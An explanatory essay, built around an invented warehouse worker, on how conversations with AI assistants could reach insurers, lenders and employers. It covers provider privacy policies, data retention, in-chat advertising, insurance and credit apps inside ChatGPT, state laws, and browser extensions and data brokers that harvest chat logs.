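# Should conversations with AI assistants be usable in insurance, credit and employment decisions?

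## How a chat could reach an insurer, a lender or an employer

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about symptoms, overdue bills, trouble at work and lawsuits. The company that runs the assistant, called the provider, usually stores the conversation as a chat log, which contains the user's messages, the assistant's replies and any files the user uploaded.

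Insurers, lenders and employers have to judge people they barely know, and they could learn a good deal from a chat log. Whether they should be able to use one in decisions about insurance, credit or employment depends partly on whether it can reach them and partly on what the law then lets them do with it.

### What a provider holds

Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects users' typed questions, files, images, audio, video and data from any service they have connected. It also holds account data, including their name, date of birth, payment details, IP address, device and rough location. Account data matter to a decision maker because they tie the text to a person.

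Many assistants also keep memories, short notes about the user that the software carries into later conversations. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found that only 4% came from a user's request to remember something. They searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some requests. About 35% of the participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not store sensitive details unless asked. That share is rough because a language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

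*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found, in a larger sample from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, that an assistant's memory tends to turn a passing symptom into a lasting diagnostic trait. The median user had written 427 prompts. Someone judging a stranger would find one line about a "chronic back problem" much more convenient than 427 prompts, but that line is more likely to be wrong.

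Providers also run automated checks for misuse and keep the resulting safety labels, sometimes for longer than the chats. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification score for up to seven. The classification score is a simple example of a derived score, a number or label that someone computes from a person's data and that can be passed on without the data.

Assistants work through reasoning steps hidden from the user and pull old memories into them, and developers probably store some of this material too, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

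### Why a chat log can reveal more than a search history

A search query is a few words that leave out the reason for the search. Someone who types "lower back pain exercises" may be in pain, or may be a physiotherapist. The same person tends to tell an assistant more, such as how long it has hurt, what they were lifting and why they haven't told their manager, because a fuller question gets a better answer. People also tell stories on social media, but they leave things out because they are writing for an audience. A chat with an assistant seems to have no audience. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that one in three AI users in a DuckDuckGo survey had told a chatbot secrets that they kept from people they trust.

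The measured advantage of chats over searches is smaller than this contrast suggests. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories donated by 212 people in India, and had a language model guess each person's traits from each source separately. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Chats gave the best guesses about age, education (0.78, against 0.73 for Google searches) and voting preference. YouTube searches did best on religion. Google searches did slightly better than chats on gender, and better on income (0.62 against 0.56), the tested trait a lender would care about most. With only 212 people, though, an income gap of that size is not strong evidence.

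The test probably understates what a raw chat log reveals. The researchers first removed messages in which people described themselves, which an insurer with the full log would have no reason to do. They also tested demographic traits and voting, not illness or debt, where the detail in a chat should be more useful. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), researchers correctly inferred 15 of 21 demographic, socioeconomic and clinical attributes from a single conversation.

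A de-identified chat log, with names and other direct identifiers removed, is still not safe to share, because its content may show who wrote it. In chats from 1,057 people in four countries, Zaman and Garimella's model predicted the user's country with an F1 score of 0.86 and gender with 0.76, even with self-descriptions removed.

The model also made systematic mistakes. It misclassified about half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical questions with men, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. It was a fairly old open model, and newer ones may do better. Still, anyone who buys such inferences also buys their errors, which most affect people who don't fit the model's stereotypes.

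### What each decision maker wants to predict

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure or lend to someone, and at what price. An insurer wants to predict how likely a person is to make a claim and how much it will cost. Weeks of questions about back pain are relevant to health, disability and income-protection cover. A car insurer would presumably be more interested in drinking, tiredness and night shifts.

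A conventional US credit score predicts repayment from payment history, the amount owed, the length and mix of a person's credit, and recent applications. Lenders have been looking beyond that record to what the industry calls alternative data. Kesari (2025) gives the example of a borrower who scrolls quickly through an online contract, which could suggest carelessness about legal obligations and therefore higher risk. If scrolling speed counts, then asking an AI assistant which bill to skip this month looks like a much stronger signal. It is unclear whether the question suggests higher or lower risk, because a person who plans for a shortfall may be more likely to repay than one who never thinks about it.

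Employers want to predict job performance and conduct, and often whether the person will stay. A chat log could contain evidence on all of this, such as a request to rewrite a CV, a complaint about a supervisor, or a confidential document pasted in for summary. It could also contain details about health and family that have little to do with the job.

### Six routes from chat to decision

Marta, an invented user, works in a warehouse. Over one spring she asks an assistant about her lower back pain, two credit cards she has fallen behind on, and finding another job.

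The provider itself might share or use Marta's chats. The most concrete route is through apps that run inside an assistant. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that when a user calls on an app, ChatGPT may share relevant conversation content with it, along with relevant memories if memory is on. The app's operator handles that information under its own terms. If Marta asks an insurer's app for a quote on income protection, the note about her back might go along with the request. A provider could also keep the log and sell only what it infers from it, such as a label marking her as short of money.

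A third party might copy and sell a person's chats. For example, Marta installs a browser extension that promises to tidy her conversations with an AI assistant. The extension's maker sells copies of them to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, often without dealing with the people concerned. A lender then buys the broker's list of people in financial difficulty.

A court might compel disclosure of chats. If Marta sues over a lifting injury, the defendant's insurer could demand hers, including the one where she wondered whether gardening had caused it. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that defence lawyers obtained a teenager's ChatGPT history in a case about social media addiction. In Marta's case, the insurer would be contesting a claim rather than pricing a policy, but she could have more money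 at stake.

Marta's employer might run the account. A person opens a consumer account for themselves under the provider's public terms, while an employer buys and administers a work account for its staff. If Marta polishes her CV on the warehouse's account during a break, an administrator with the right permissions can read the chat and learn that she is leaving.

Marta might also hand the log over on request. OpenAI lets users export their whole ChatGPT history, so a lender could ask her to upload hers in return for a better rate, and she might reasonably fear that a refusal would count against her. People have already shared their logs for money. Participants in Zaman and Garimella's study uploaded their complete histories for a payment set above the local minimum wage. However, they were contributing to research that had ethical review and removed their names, whereas a lender would be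 offering a loan.

Finally, the log might leak. In October 2026, *Millions of AI files exposed in leak* (Garlick, 2026) reported that 302.ai, a service that bundles other companies' AI tools, had exposed 17.6 million files, including chatbot logs from businesses. Users sometimes expose their own chats by accident. In July, according to Tech Times UK, Claude conversations that people had shared by link appeared in Google's results. If Marta had sent a friend such a link, a recruiter who searched her name might have found it.

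### Collecting, passing on and using

Arguments about these routes often treat three separate questions as one: whether someone may collect the data, whether they may pass it on, and whether the insurer, lender or employer may use it in the decision. Permission for one step does not imply permission for the next.

Different rules can apply to collecting, sharing and using a chat. The provider may collect what Marta typed about her back pain, since she sent it and accepted the terms. Whether it may pass the text to an insurer depends on those terms, her settings and the law where she lives, and after the transfer the insurer's terms apply. If the chat leaked instead, nobody had a right to pass it on, but a rule against leaking does not by itself stop a recruiter who has already read it from turning her down.

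Only a use ban, which forbids a decision maker to rely on a kind of data however it was obtained, would deal with that recruiter. It would apply even if Marta volunteered the chat. Credit already has something close to this. Kesari notes that society has come to treat postcodes and medical debt as unfair inputs to a credit calculation, and the objection is to using them, not collecting them. Kesari also argues that such judgements have always relied on intuitive stories about why a fact should matter, so regulators struggle with a signal as strange as scrolling speed. Chats pose nearly the opposite problem, because they are full of stories. Someone who writes "Behind on two cards and looking for another job" sounds like a bad risk, whether or not the remark predicts missed payments.

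The three questions also have to cover scores derived from chats. A law that restricted only chat logs might stop a provider from sending Marta's messages to a lender but still let it send a label computed from them. Zweifel-Keegan similarly argues that limits covering only a chatbot's inputs and outputs may miss the inferences and memories stored in between.

### Whether insurers or lenders already do this

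Searches up to early December 2026 found no insurer or lender that uses people's general assistant chats in underwriting. Insurers are, however, rushing to launch their own apps inside the assistants. OpenAI approved the first insurance app in ChatGPT, from the Spanish insurer Tuio, in February 2026. *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) lists several that followed, including one from Liberty Mutual, the first major US carrier to launch one, initially for drivers in seven states. The French broker APRIL's motorcycle and car product goes furthest on that list. It gathers the customer's details in conversation, sends them to live pricing engines and returns a quote based on real underwriting conditions. By June the British insurer Aviva had extended its app to life insurance (Hughes, 2026, *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app*), where health matters a great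 deal.

Tuio's app is the closest to a documented use. Two months after its launch, Insurance Post's *How ChatGPT insurance apps are changing underwriting* described it as already transforming how the company understands its customers and "potentially prices risk". In the article, co-founder Juan Garcia explained how Tuio analyses customers' conversations with the app. Those customers know that an insurer is asking, so this is more like a recorded call with a broker than an insurer reading Marta's conversations from the spring. The worry is that an app could also receive things a customer said outside it, because OpenAI allows relevant parts of the wider conversation, and memories, to go to an app. No published evidence turned up that any insurer has priced a policy on material that arrived this way.

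In lending, personalized offers look more clearly separated from the chat for now. Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, launched a loans app in ChatGPT in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Experian Deploys ChatGPT App to Capture Personal Loan Shoppers*, users can explore loans in the chat but go to Experian's site to compare offers tailored to their credit profile.

The absence of known cases doesn't show that there are none. Insurers and lenders seldom publish the full list of inputs to their pricing models, and the first insurance app is less than a year old, so there has been little time for a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry to reveal a practice. The practice might also be rare because chats are messy, inferences from them go wrong in the ways Zaman and Garimella describe, and an insurer can often ask about a bad back on the application form. Use of a derived score would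 be the hardest to detect, because a lender that bought one from a broker might not know that chats had been used to produce it.

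## What chatbot companies promise about conversations, and what they earn from them

In the United States, what a provider may do with Marta's chats depends mostly on what it has promised her. Congress has never passed a general privacy law. About twenty states have, but those laws mainly let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Privacy policies have some force because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own policy. Companies often change the wording of these policies.

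Two comparisons cover most of the large assistants. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) covers the published documents and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek as of February 2026. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as of May 2025. Both rely on what the companies publish, so they show what the companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they do in practice.

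### Training, human review and deletion

Developers train new models partly on old conversations, and both comparisons found that they use consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policy doesn't mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. DeepSeek says users can opt out but doesn't clearly explain how.

Training on conversations probably matters less to an insurer or lender than it first appears. Researchers have extracted long passages of famous novels from commercial models, but they usually gave the model a known opening line. Nobody trying to recover Marta's chats would have such a line, and Christakis found few documented cases of mainstream chatbots repeating identifiable private conversations. Training matters more because it gives a provider a reason to keep the text longer and let people read it.

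| Assistant | Source and date of terms | Training on consumer chats | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, May 2026 | On unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, longer for safety or legal reasons |
| Claude | Anthropic, July 2026 | On unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
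| Gemini | Christakis, February 2026 | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed, even if the user deletes them |
| Grok | Christakis, February 2026 | On unless the user opts out | About 30 days for private chats; no separate period for reviewed ones |
| DeepSeek | Christakis, February 2026 | Allowed, but the default is unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats |
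| Meta AI | King and colleagues, May 2025 | On, with no clear opt-out | Indefinitely |
| Copilot | King and colleagues, May 2025 | On unless the user opts out | Not indefinitely, apart from some safety and quality records |
| Nova | King and colleagues, May 2025 | Apparently on | Indefinitely |

Opting out of training has limits. At OpenAI and xAI, a user who has switched training off but clicks thumbs-up on one reply may make the whole conversation available for training. Anthropic also makes an exception for chats that its safety systems flag. Google's "Keep Activity" setting controls both training and saved history, so a Gemini user who wants to return to last week's conversation about a medical problem has to allow training too.

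Every provider in Christakis's comparison also reserves the right to let people read some chats for quality, safety or support. Google is the most open about this and warns Gemini users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It detaches a chat from the user's account before review, but the chat can still contain names and distinctive facts. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from chat data they obtained.

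Deletion therefore removes the copy that Marta can see and most of the others, but not necessarily all of them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a conversation for five years if the user gives feedback on it, such as a thumbs-down. It keeps safety scores longest, for up to seven years. Christakis explains that the scores help the company see whether a filter is flagging conversations more or less often than before. The scores would be a poor guide to creditworthiness, but a life insurer might like to know that somebody had triggered a filter for drugs.

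### What "we do not sell your data" leaves open

All five providers in Christakis's comparison make some version of this promise, and Christakis considers the commitments genuine. The promise rules out the simplest feared case, in which a provider sells chats to an insurer or a data broker. A company that sold chats while promising not to would be deceiving its users, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it.

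But "sell" has a legal meaning in these policies, taken largely from California, where a sale is a transfer of personal information to a third party in return for money or something else of value. OpenAI puts the word in quotation marks in its US policy and says in the next sentence that it may share limited data with selected marketing partners. California treats that as "sharing" for targeted advertising, a separate category with its own opt-out, so a promise not to sell doesn't cover it. The purpose is fairly mundane, since OpenAI wants to advertise itself on other companies' sites and apps.

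Vendors that host the chats, answer support requests or run safety checks also fall outside the definition. The law calls them processors when they handle data only on the provider's instructions. European law requires a contract that holds them to those instructions, and OpenAI describes its service providers in similar terms. A cloud company that hosts Marta's conversation can't lawfully use it to price her insurance. Christakis complains that providers rarely reveal which of these firms can see readable text, so users can't judge the risk of a leak.

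Affiliates, meaning companies under the same ownership, have more freedom. OpenAI lets its affiliates use personal data in any way consistent with its own policy. Grok's rules can be confusing because they depend on which app a person uses. xAI promises not to sell personal information, but people who use Grok inside X, the social network xAI bought in March 2025, are subject to X's terms. Since January 2026, those terms have counted prompts and replies as user content, which X may use for any purpose and license to others.

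The provider's own products are a larger gap, because a company that uses data itself hasn't sold it. OpenAI may use chats to develop new features and to personalize a user's experience across its services. If it began matching people with loans, its promise not to sell wouldn't stop it from using what Marta wrote about her credit cards. Its US policy does set one limit, near the end, where OpenAI undertakes not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. As King and colleagues summarize California's definition, sensitive data include health, religion, union membership and specific financial account information. The list doesn't include being behind on payments or looking for a new job, so the undertaking seems to protect what Marta wrote about her back but not most of the rest.

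OpenAI can also disclose data when the law requires it, to protect itself against legal liability, or if it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms. Anthropic can disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm or fraud. In January 2026 it could disclose personal data to third parties "to protect against fraud or credit risk", but the version in force since 8 July no longer mentions credit risk, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. The old phrase was probably boilerplate about customers who don't pay their bills, but read literally, it might have covered a disclosure to a bank.

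Both companies allow personal data to pass to a new owner if they go bankrupt or are bought. California doesn't count such a transfer as a sale, but it requires the new owner to notify people before using their data in a materially different way. OpenAI may also share de-identified data with third parties for purposes such as improving its services, though the text of a conversation can still reveal who wrote it.

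Finally, a company can change the promise. Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the move to an opt-out model for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic (2025) notified existing users, gave them until 8 October to decide, and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats, but after that date nobody could continue using Claude without choosing. OpenAI promises only to post a dated new version of its policy, unless the law requires more. ConductAtlas has captured about twenty versions of that policy, including revisions in June and September 2026, after the May text described here.

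### Advertising inside the chat

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort. On 9 February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. As context, Christakis notes that OpenAI lost nearly $8 billion in 2025 and that about 95% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had no paid subscription. The first advertisers paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared and had to commit to spending at least $200,000. By the end of April, according to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year.

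The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI matches them to the current conversation. If personalization is on, as it is by default, OpenAI may also use the person's past chats, stored memories and reactions to earlier ads. Users can turn this setting off.

OpenAI says that advertisers receive aggregate performance figures and never see conversations, and that ads don't influence the answers. It also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, including health, mental health and politics. Christakis noted that this last rule limits where an ad may appear, but that OpenAI makes no equally clear commitment about the profile used to choose it. OpenAI's promise not to draw inferences from sensitive data narrows that gap for Americans, but it doesn't cover debts.

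Since the spring, OpenAI's US policy has also allowed it to receive data from advertisers, such as what people bought from them, to measure whether the ads worked. The ad business is no longer confined to the American test. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, allows personalized ads on the Free and Go plans where they are available, and OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), updated in October, refer advertisers in Brazil to a separate version.

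Advertising looks like the most likely way, under these policies, for Marta's chats to affect what she pays for credit. Suppose she asks which card to pay first and sees an ad for an expensive consolidation loan. If the system tends to show cheap loans to people who sound solvent and expensive ones to people who sound desperate, it has sorted her before she applies to any lender. There is no published evidence that OpenAI's system works this way. A lender could also learn about users from their clicks. If it could place an ad specifically in conversations about missed payments, it would know that everyone who clicked had been discussing them, even though OpenAI had sent it no chats. How serious this is depends on how narrowly OpenAI lets advertisers target their ads.

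The law already covers some ad targeting. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over how its software decided who saw housing ads. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to target ads by profiling people with specially protected data, such as data about their health or religion. Christakis notes that this ban applies even if the user consents.

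Meta went further than OpenAI in October 2025, when it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and Meta offered no separate opt-out to people who use the assistant. It said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. That list doesn't include money worries, so under the announced policy a person who tells Meta AI that they have fallen behind on the rent could see different ads on Instagram.

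Other companies have kept ads out of their assistants, at least for now. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in Gemini, although Christakis cites a trade press report that Google had discussed ad placements with media buyers. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats, in its summary of the July 2026 terms, that Claude remains ad-free. Anthropic had earlier promised only to explain why if it ever needed to reconsider. It earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so staying ad-free costs it less.

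Advertising gives a chatbot provider a good commercial reason not to sell chat logs to insurers or lenders, because a detailed profile is worth more when no competitor has a copy. But it also gives the provider a reason to keep conversations longer and learn more from them, which makes the stored data more valuable to anyone who later obtains it by court order, theft or takeover.

### Products for health, money, insurance and work

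Ads lead people to other companies' offers. Providers are also building services in which the assistant itself presents the offer or the advice behind it. The rules on using chats differ by field.

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate area where people can connect medical records and fitness apps, and said it would not train its foundation models on those conversations. That month Anthropic added a separate health-data policy for users who connect health apps in US states with special laws on such data. Both steps are welcome, but neither puts the assistant under HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, which binds doctors, health insurers and their contractors. If Marta copies a record from her doctor into an assistant for her own use, HIPAA generally doesn't protect that copy. Christakis proposes that providers offer a "Sealed Mode" for such conversations, with tighter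 limits on reuse and staff access.

Whether a health chat could lawfully inform an insurance offer depends on the kind of insurance. In the United States, insurers selling ordinary individual health cover can't base premiums on medical history, so a chat about back pain shouldn't change the price. Disability and life insurers can ask about medical history, and if Marta let one of their apps see the conversation, no general federal rule would stop the insurer from considering it.

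In November 2025 OpenAI and Intuit, which owns the credit-comparison service Credit Karma, announced a deal worth more than $100 million to bring Intuit's products into ChatGPT, including help with finding credit cards and loans. As with other apps in ChatGPT, parts of the conversation may go to Intuit, whose own terms then apply. A US lender may generally consider what an applicant tells it, as long as it doesn't discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and it must give reasons if it refuses credit. Different rules apply if the information reaches the lender as a report or score from someone else, and those rules are important in the case against the hiring company Eightfold.

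**Insurance shopping.** The insurers' apps inside ChatGPT work under the same arrangement, and in the United States, state insurance law governs how insurers use the data they receive. Colorado, for example, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar traits. The rule restricts only unfairly discriminatory effects, so an insurer that avoided them could still use the data.

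**Recruitment.** In September 2025 OpenAI announced a jobs platform that would use AI to match candidates with employers, with a launch planned for mid-2026. Because OpenAI would do the matching itself, a candidate's chats could influence which employers saw their name without leaving the company. OpenAI's existing US policy is probably broad enough to permit using chats this way, since it lets the company personalize its services and develop new ones, although a sensible company would write separate terms for job matching. Those terms would matter to candidates who had asked ChatGPT for advice about problems at work, such as a difficult manager.

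Anthropic commits in its policy not to rely solely on automated processing for decisions that significantly affect people, for example in their financial circumstances. The commitment doesn't bind lenders or employers that use its models, and it covers only decisions in which no human takes part.

Google's position is harder to classify because Gemini connects to so many other services. When a user links it to Gmail, Photos or another service, Google uses the data to create what it calls "personal insights" about the user and their relationships. According to Google's documents, these can touch on race, religion and health. They resemble derived scores, even if they don't take that form, and a company that uses them only internally can truthfully promise not to sell them.

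### Rules for customers who use the models

Providers' published rules on insurance, credit and hiring limit how customers may use the AI in those fields, not whether users' chats may be used in such decisions. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in insurance, credit, employment and several other areas without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI has a similar ban. Anthropic's usage policy treats consumer-facing uses in these fields as high-risk, and requires a qualified person to check the output and the business to disclose that it uses AI.

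Each of these clauses governs what a customer does with the model. A lender that uses an OpenAI model to read loan applications must keep a person in the process, which protects applicants against an unexplained refusal by software. But the lender may still give the model any information it lawfully holds. If Marta has uploaded her chats to the file, the clause on high-stakes decisions requires someone to look at the result but doesn't require the lender to remove the chats. If the lender reads the chats without AI, or with another company's model, OpenAI's rules don't apply.

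OpenAI also bans using its services to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling. The ban would cover some uses of a chat log, such as scoring Marta's conscientiousness from her prompts. But the agreement is between OpenAI and the lender. Marta isn't a party to it and would have trouble finding out about a breach. The usual penalty is that the lender loses its account.

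### Where the law makes the promise binding

A few states have put limits like these into law, so a provider can't remove them by changing its own policy. Most of these laws cover either a particular kind of chatbot or a particular kind of data.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which people use for something like friendship. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The law doesn't restrict what operators do with the conversations.

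Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 can apply to chatbots, though it isn't specifically about them. A company needs a person's consent to collect or share health data beyond what is necessary for the service they requested, and a signed authorization to sell it. Individuals can sue under the law. For a Washington resident, it would turn much of a general assistant's promise not to sell data into a legal duty, but only for health data, so it wouldn't cover a conversation about credit cards.

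Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, comes closest to a law about chat logs. The supplier of a mental health chatbot may not sell or share a Utah user's identifiable health information, or anything the user types, with a third party. It also may not use what the user types to decide whether to show them an ad, or which one. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. The law goes further than any of the company policies described here because it protects the whole conversation and restricts the supplier's own advertising as well as transfers to others.

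The Utah law applies only to a chatbot that its maker presents as offering therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can offer it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't market their general assistants as therapists, so they would presumably argue that the law doesn't cover these products, even though many people use them for therapy. A user could reply that a reasonable person would believe the assistants can provide such help.

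Even where the law applies, an exception allows a supplier to give a user's health information to the user's health plan if the user requests it. That makes sense for someone who wants a claim paid, but an insurer could also encourage users to make the request.

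## Conversations copied by browser extensions, sold by brokers and exposed in breaches

A provider's promise not to sell chats binds only the provider, not the maker of a browser extension Marta has installed. Such an extension can copy a conversation while she is having it. The best-documented commercial collection of chat logs worked this way.

### The Urban VPN case

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension marketed as making browsing more private by sending the user's traffic through another computer. On 15 December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that the extension copied its users' conversations with eight AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. It had more than six million users on Chrome alone, an average rating of 4.7 stars and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after a review.

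Many browser extensions have permission to run code in the pages a user visits. When someone opened one of the eight assistants, Urban's extension added a script to the page, and the traffic between the page and the assistant passed through it. The script copied each prompt and reply, along with the time, a conversation identifier and the model's name, and the extension sent the copies to Urban's servers. Encryption didn't prevent this, because it protects text travelling between the browser and the provider, and the script ran inside the browser. The provider's privacy settings wouldn't have helped either. Even if Marta had switched off training and deleted the chat about her credit cards, Urban would still have had its copy.

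The copying began with version 5.5.0, which Urban released on 9 July 2025. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had already installed the VPN received the new code too. It ran whether or not the VPN was connected. Urban also advertised a feature called AI Protection, which warned people who were about to give a chatbot their email address or phone number. Koi found that switching this feature off did not stop the copying, and that users had to disable or remove the extension to stop it.

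Koi found the same code in seven more store listings from the same publisher, including an ad blocker and a "browser guard", and the installations totalled just over eight million across Chrome and Microsoft Edge. That figure is an upper limit on the number of people affected, since not every installation represents a victim, as *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report on the case, points out. Some of these users will never have opened an assistant, and others will have installed two of the extensions.

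Whether users agreed to this depends on which of Urban's disclosures one reads. The consent screen at setup listed "ChatAI communication" alongside the pages a person visits, and gave protection as the purpose. In its privacy policy, which it had updated two weeks before the release, Urban reserved the right to collect both prompts and replies, and added, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." On the Chrome store page, Urban declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. Tom's Guide's *This VPN is harvesting your AI conversations* separately checked the policy and the store page and found the same wording. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated consent screen, and those who did see it could not use the VPN without accepting the copying.

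Urban's policy also lists its affiliate BiScience, a data broker, as a recipient. Security researchers, including John Tuckner of Secure Annex, had already documented how BiScience gathered the browsing histories of millions of people and tied them to persistent device identifiers, which stay the same from one visit to the next. According to the policy, BiScience uses the "raw data" to create insights that it shares commercially with business partners. A few months earlier, in the store listing for Urban VPN's *Urban Browser Guard*, Urban had described the browsing data it shared as "aggregated, anonymized". A lender could learn a lot about Marta from raw text, but nothing from aggregated data such as a chart of what a million people asked last month.

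It isn't public how many conversations BiScience received, or whether its customers saw whole chats or only summaries. Urban denies that it collected conversations covertly. Koi sells protection against extensions like this one, so it benefits from alarm about them. Its statement that users' chats were "sold" also goes further than the documents it quotes, which mention disclosure and commercial use. But the extension's code shows the copying, and the policy openly allows it.

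### What a paying customer could find

Some companies sell access to searchable collections of chats. Lee Dryburgh, a consultant whose small firm advises businesses on their visibility in AI answers, tested one such collection. The seller works in "generative engine optimization", the trade of getting brands mentioned by chatbots, and its customers want to know what people ask chatbots. According to SC Media, which cites The Register, his 205 searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 people, in 20 sensitive categories. The material included medical information, birth dates and statements about immigration status.

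Dryburgh's test shows that a customer could find sensitive prompts by topic, with two or three new ones per search. Because he was looking for such prompts, it doesn't show how common they are in the database. He also works in the same trade as the seller, which may have made his criticism harsher.

The database identified each person only by a hash, a string of characters computed from an input such as an email address or account number that nobody can feasibly turn back into that input. But it also included the person's own words in full. Dryburgh found real names, medical record numbers and diagnosis codes in them, according to Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info*, which quotes The Register's report.

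Hashing user identifiers does not make conversations anonymous, because it leaves the text unchanged. If Marta pastes her CV into a chat and asks for a better opening paragraph, the text still contains her name, address and employment history.

A less obvious problem is that the same input always gives the same hash. The seller needs this to tell that two prompts came from one person, but it also means that one revealing prompt identifies the person behind all the others. Once a customer has found Marta's CV, it can look up everything else under the same hash, including her question about gardening and her back. Most people appeared only once in Dryburgh's results, since the 490 prompts came from at least 435 users, but he was searching by topic and not collecting each person's history.

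Anyone who can guess what was hashed can compute the same hash. If a seller made its identifiers by hashing email addresses without adding a secret value, a lender could hash the address on a loan application and check for a match. Advertisers routinely match customer lists this way. It isn't known what Dryburgh's seller hashed. A random number that the extension generated at installation would be much harder to connect to an applicant.

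Some sellers say they remove names before they store the text, which would remove the easiest clues. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of real conversations with commercial GPT models, found identifying details in unexpected tasks, including 48% of translation requests. It also found that software that searches for identifiers misses much of what is sensitive, such as drug habits. Even without names, the content of a chat can reveal traits of its writer such as country and gender, as Zaman and Garimella's tests suggest.

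The sellers say people agreed to this. One company told The Register that its data was "100 percent opt-in by the end-user" and complied with European and Californian privacy law, as quoted in Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers*. The article also quotes a claim of access to more than 150 million real conversations, mainly from people who had opted in to tracking.

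The strength of this reply depends on the opt-in. If the opt-in resembles Urban's consent screen, the reply is weak, because few people would understand from a line about protection that a marketing company would get their questions about debt. European law requires consent to be specific and informed. Compliance with Californian law is weaker evidence of consent, because that law generally lets a company sell an adult's data until the person objects.

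MFour's *What AI Conversation Theft Means for Market Research* describes a better arrangement, a research panel whose members choose to share their ChatGPT logs, are paid and can leave at any time. MFour says it takes in a million conversations a month and strips out identifying details first. But its selling point is that it can link each conversation to the same person's app use, web browsing, purchases from receipts and visits to places by GPS. The panel therefore has some of the most detailed profiles as well as the clearest consent. Its members have agreed to market research, not to a life insurer reading their chats, and whether a buyer could use the chats that way would depend on MFour's contracts.

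### Theft, shared links and open databases

The dispute over Urban is about disclosure, but other extensions lied about what they collected. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions, with more than 900,000 downloads between them, that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar. They asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", then sent users' complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations, and the address of every open tab, to a remote server every 30 minutes. Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users* dates the disclosure to 29 December 2025, two weeks after Koi's. The larger extension had 600,000 downloads and, like Urban's, a "Featured" badge, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Google's store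 no longer offers either extension, but that doesn't recover the conversations already copied.

Browser extensions continued to copy AI conversations after earlier cases became public. In June 2026, researchers at MalExt Sentry found two ad blockers with about 90,000 users that recorded conversations on eight AI platforms. Notebookcheck reports that the extensions did block ads, which gave users little reason to be suspicious.

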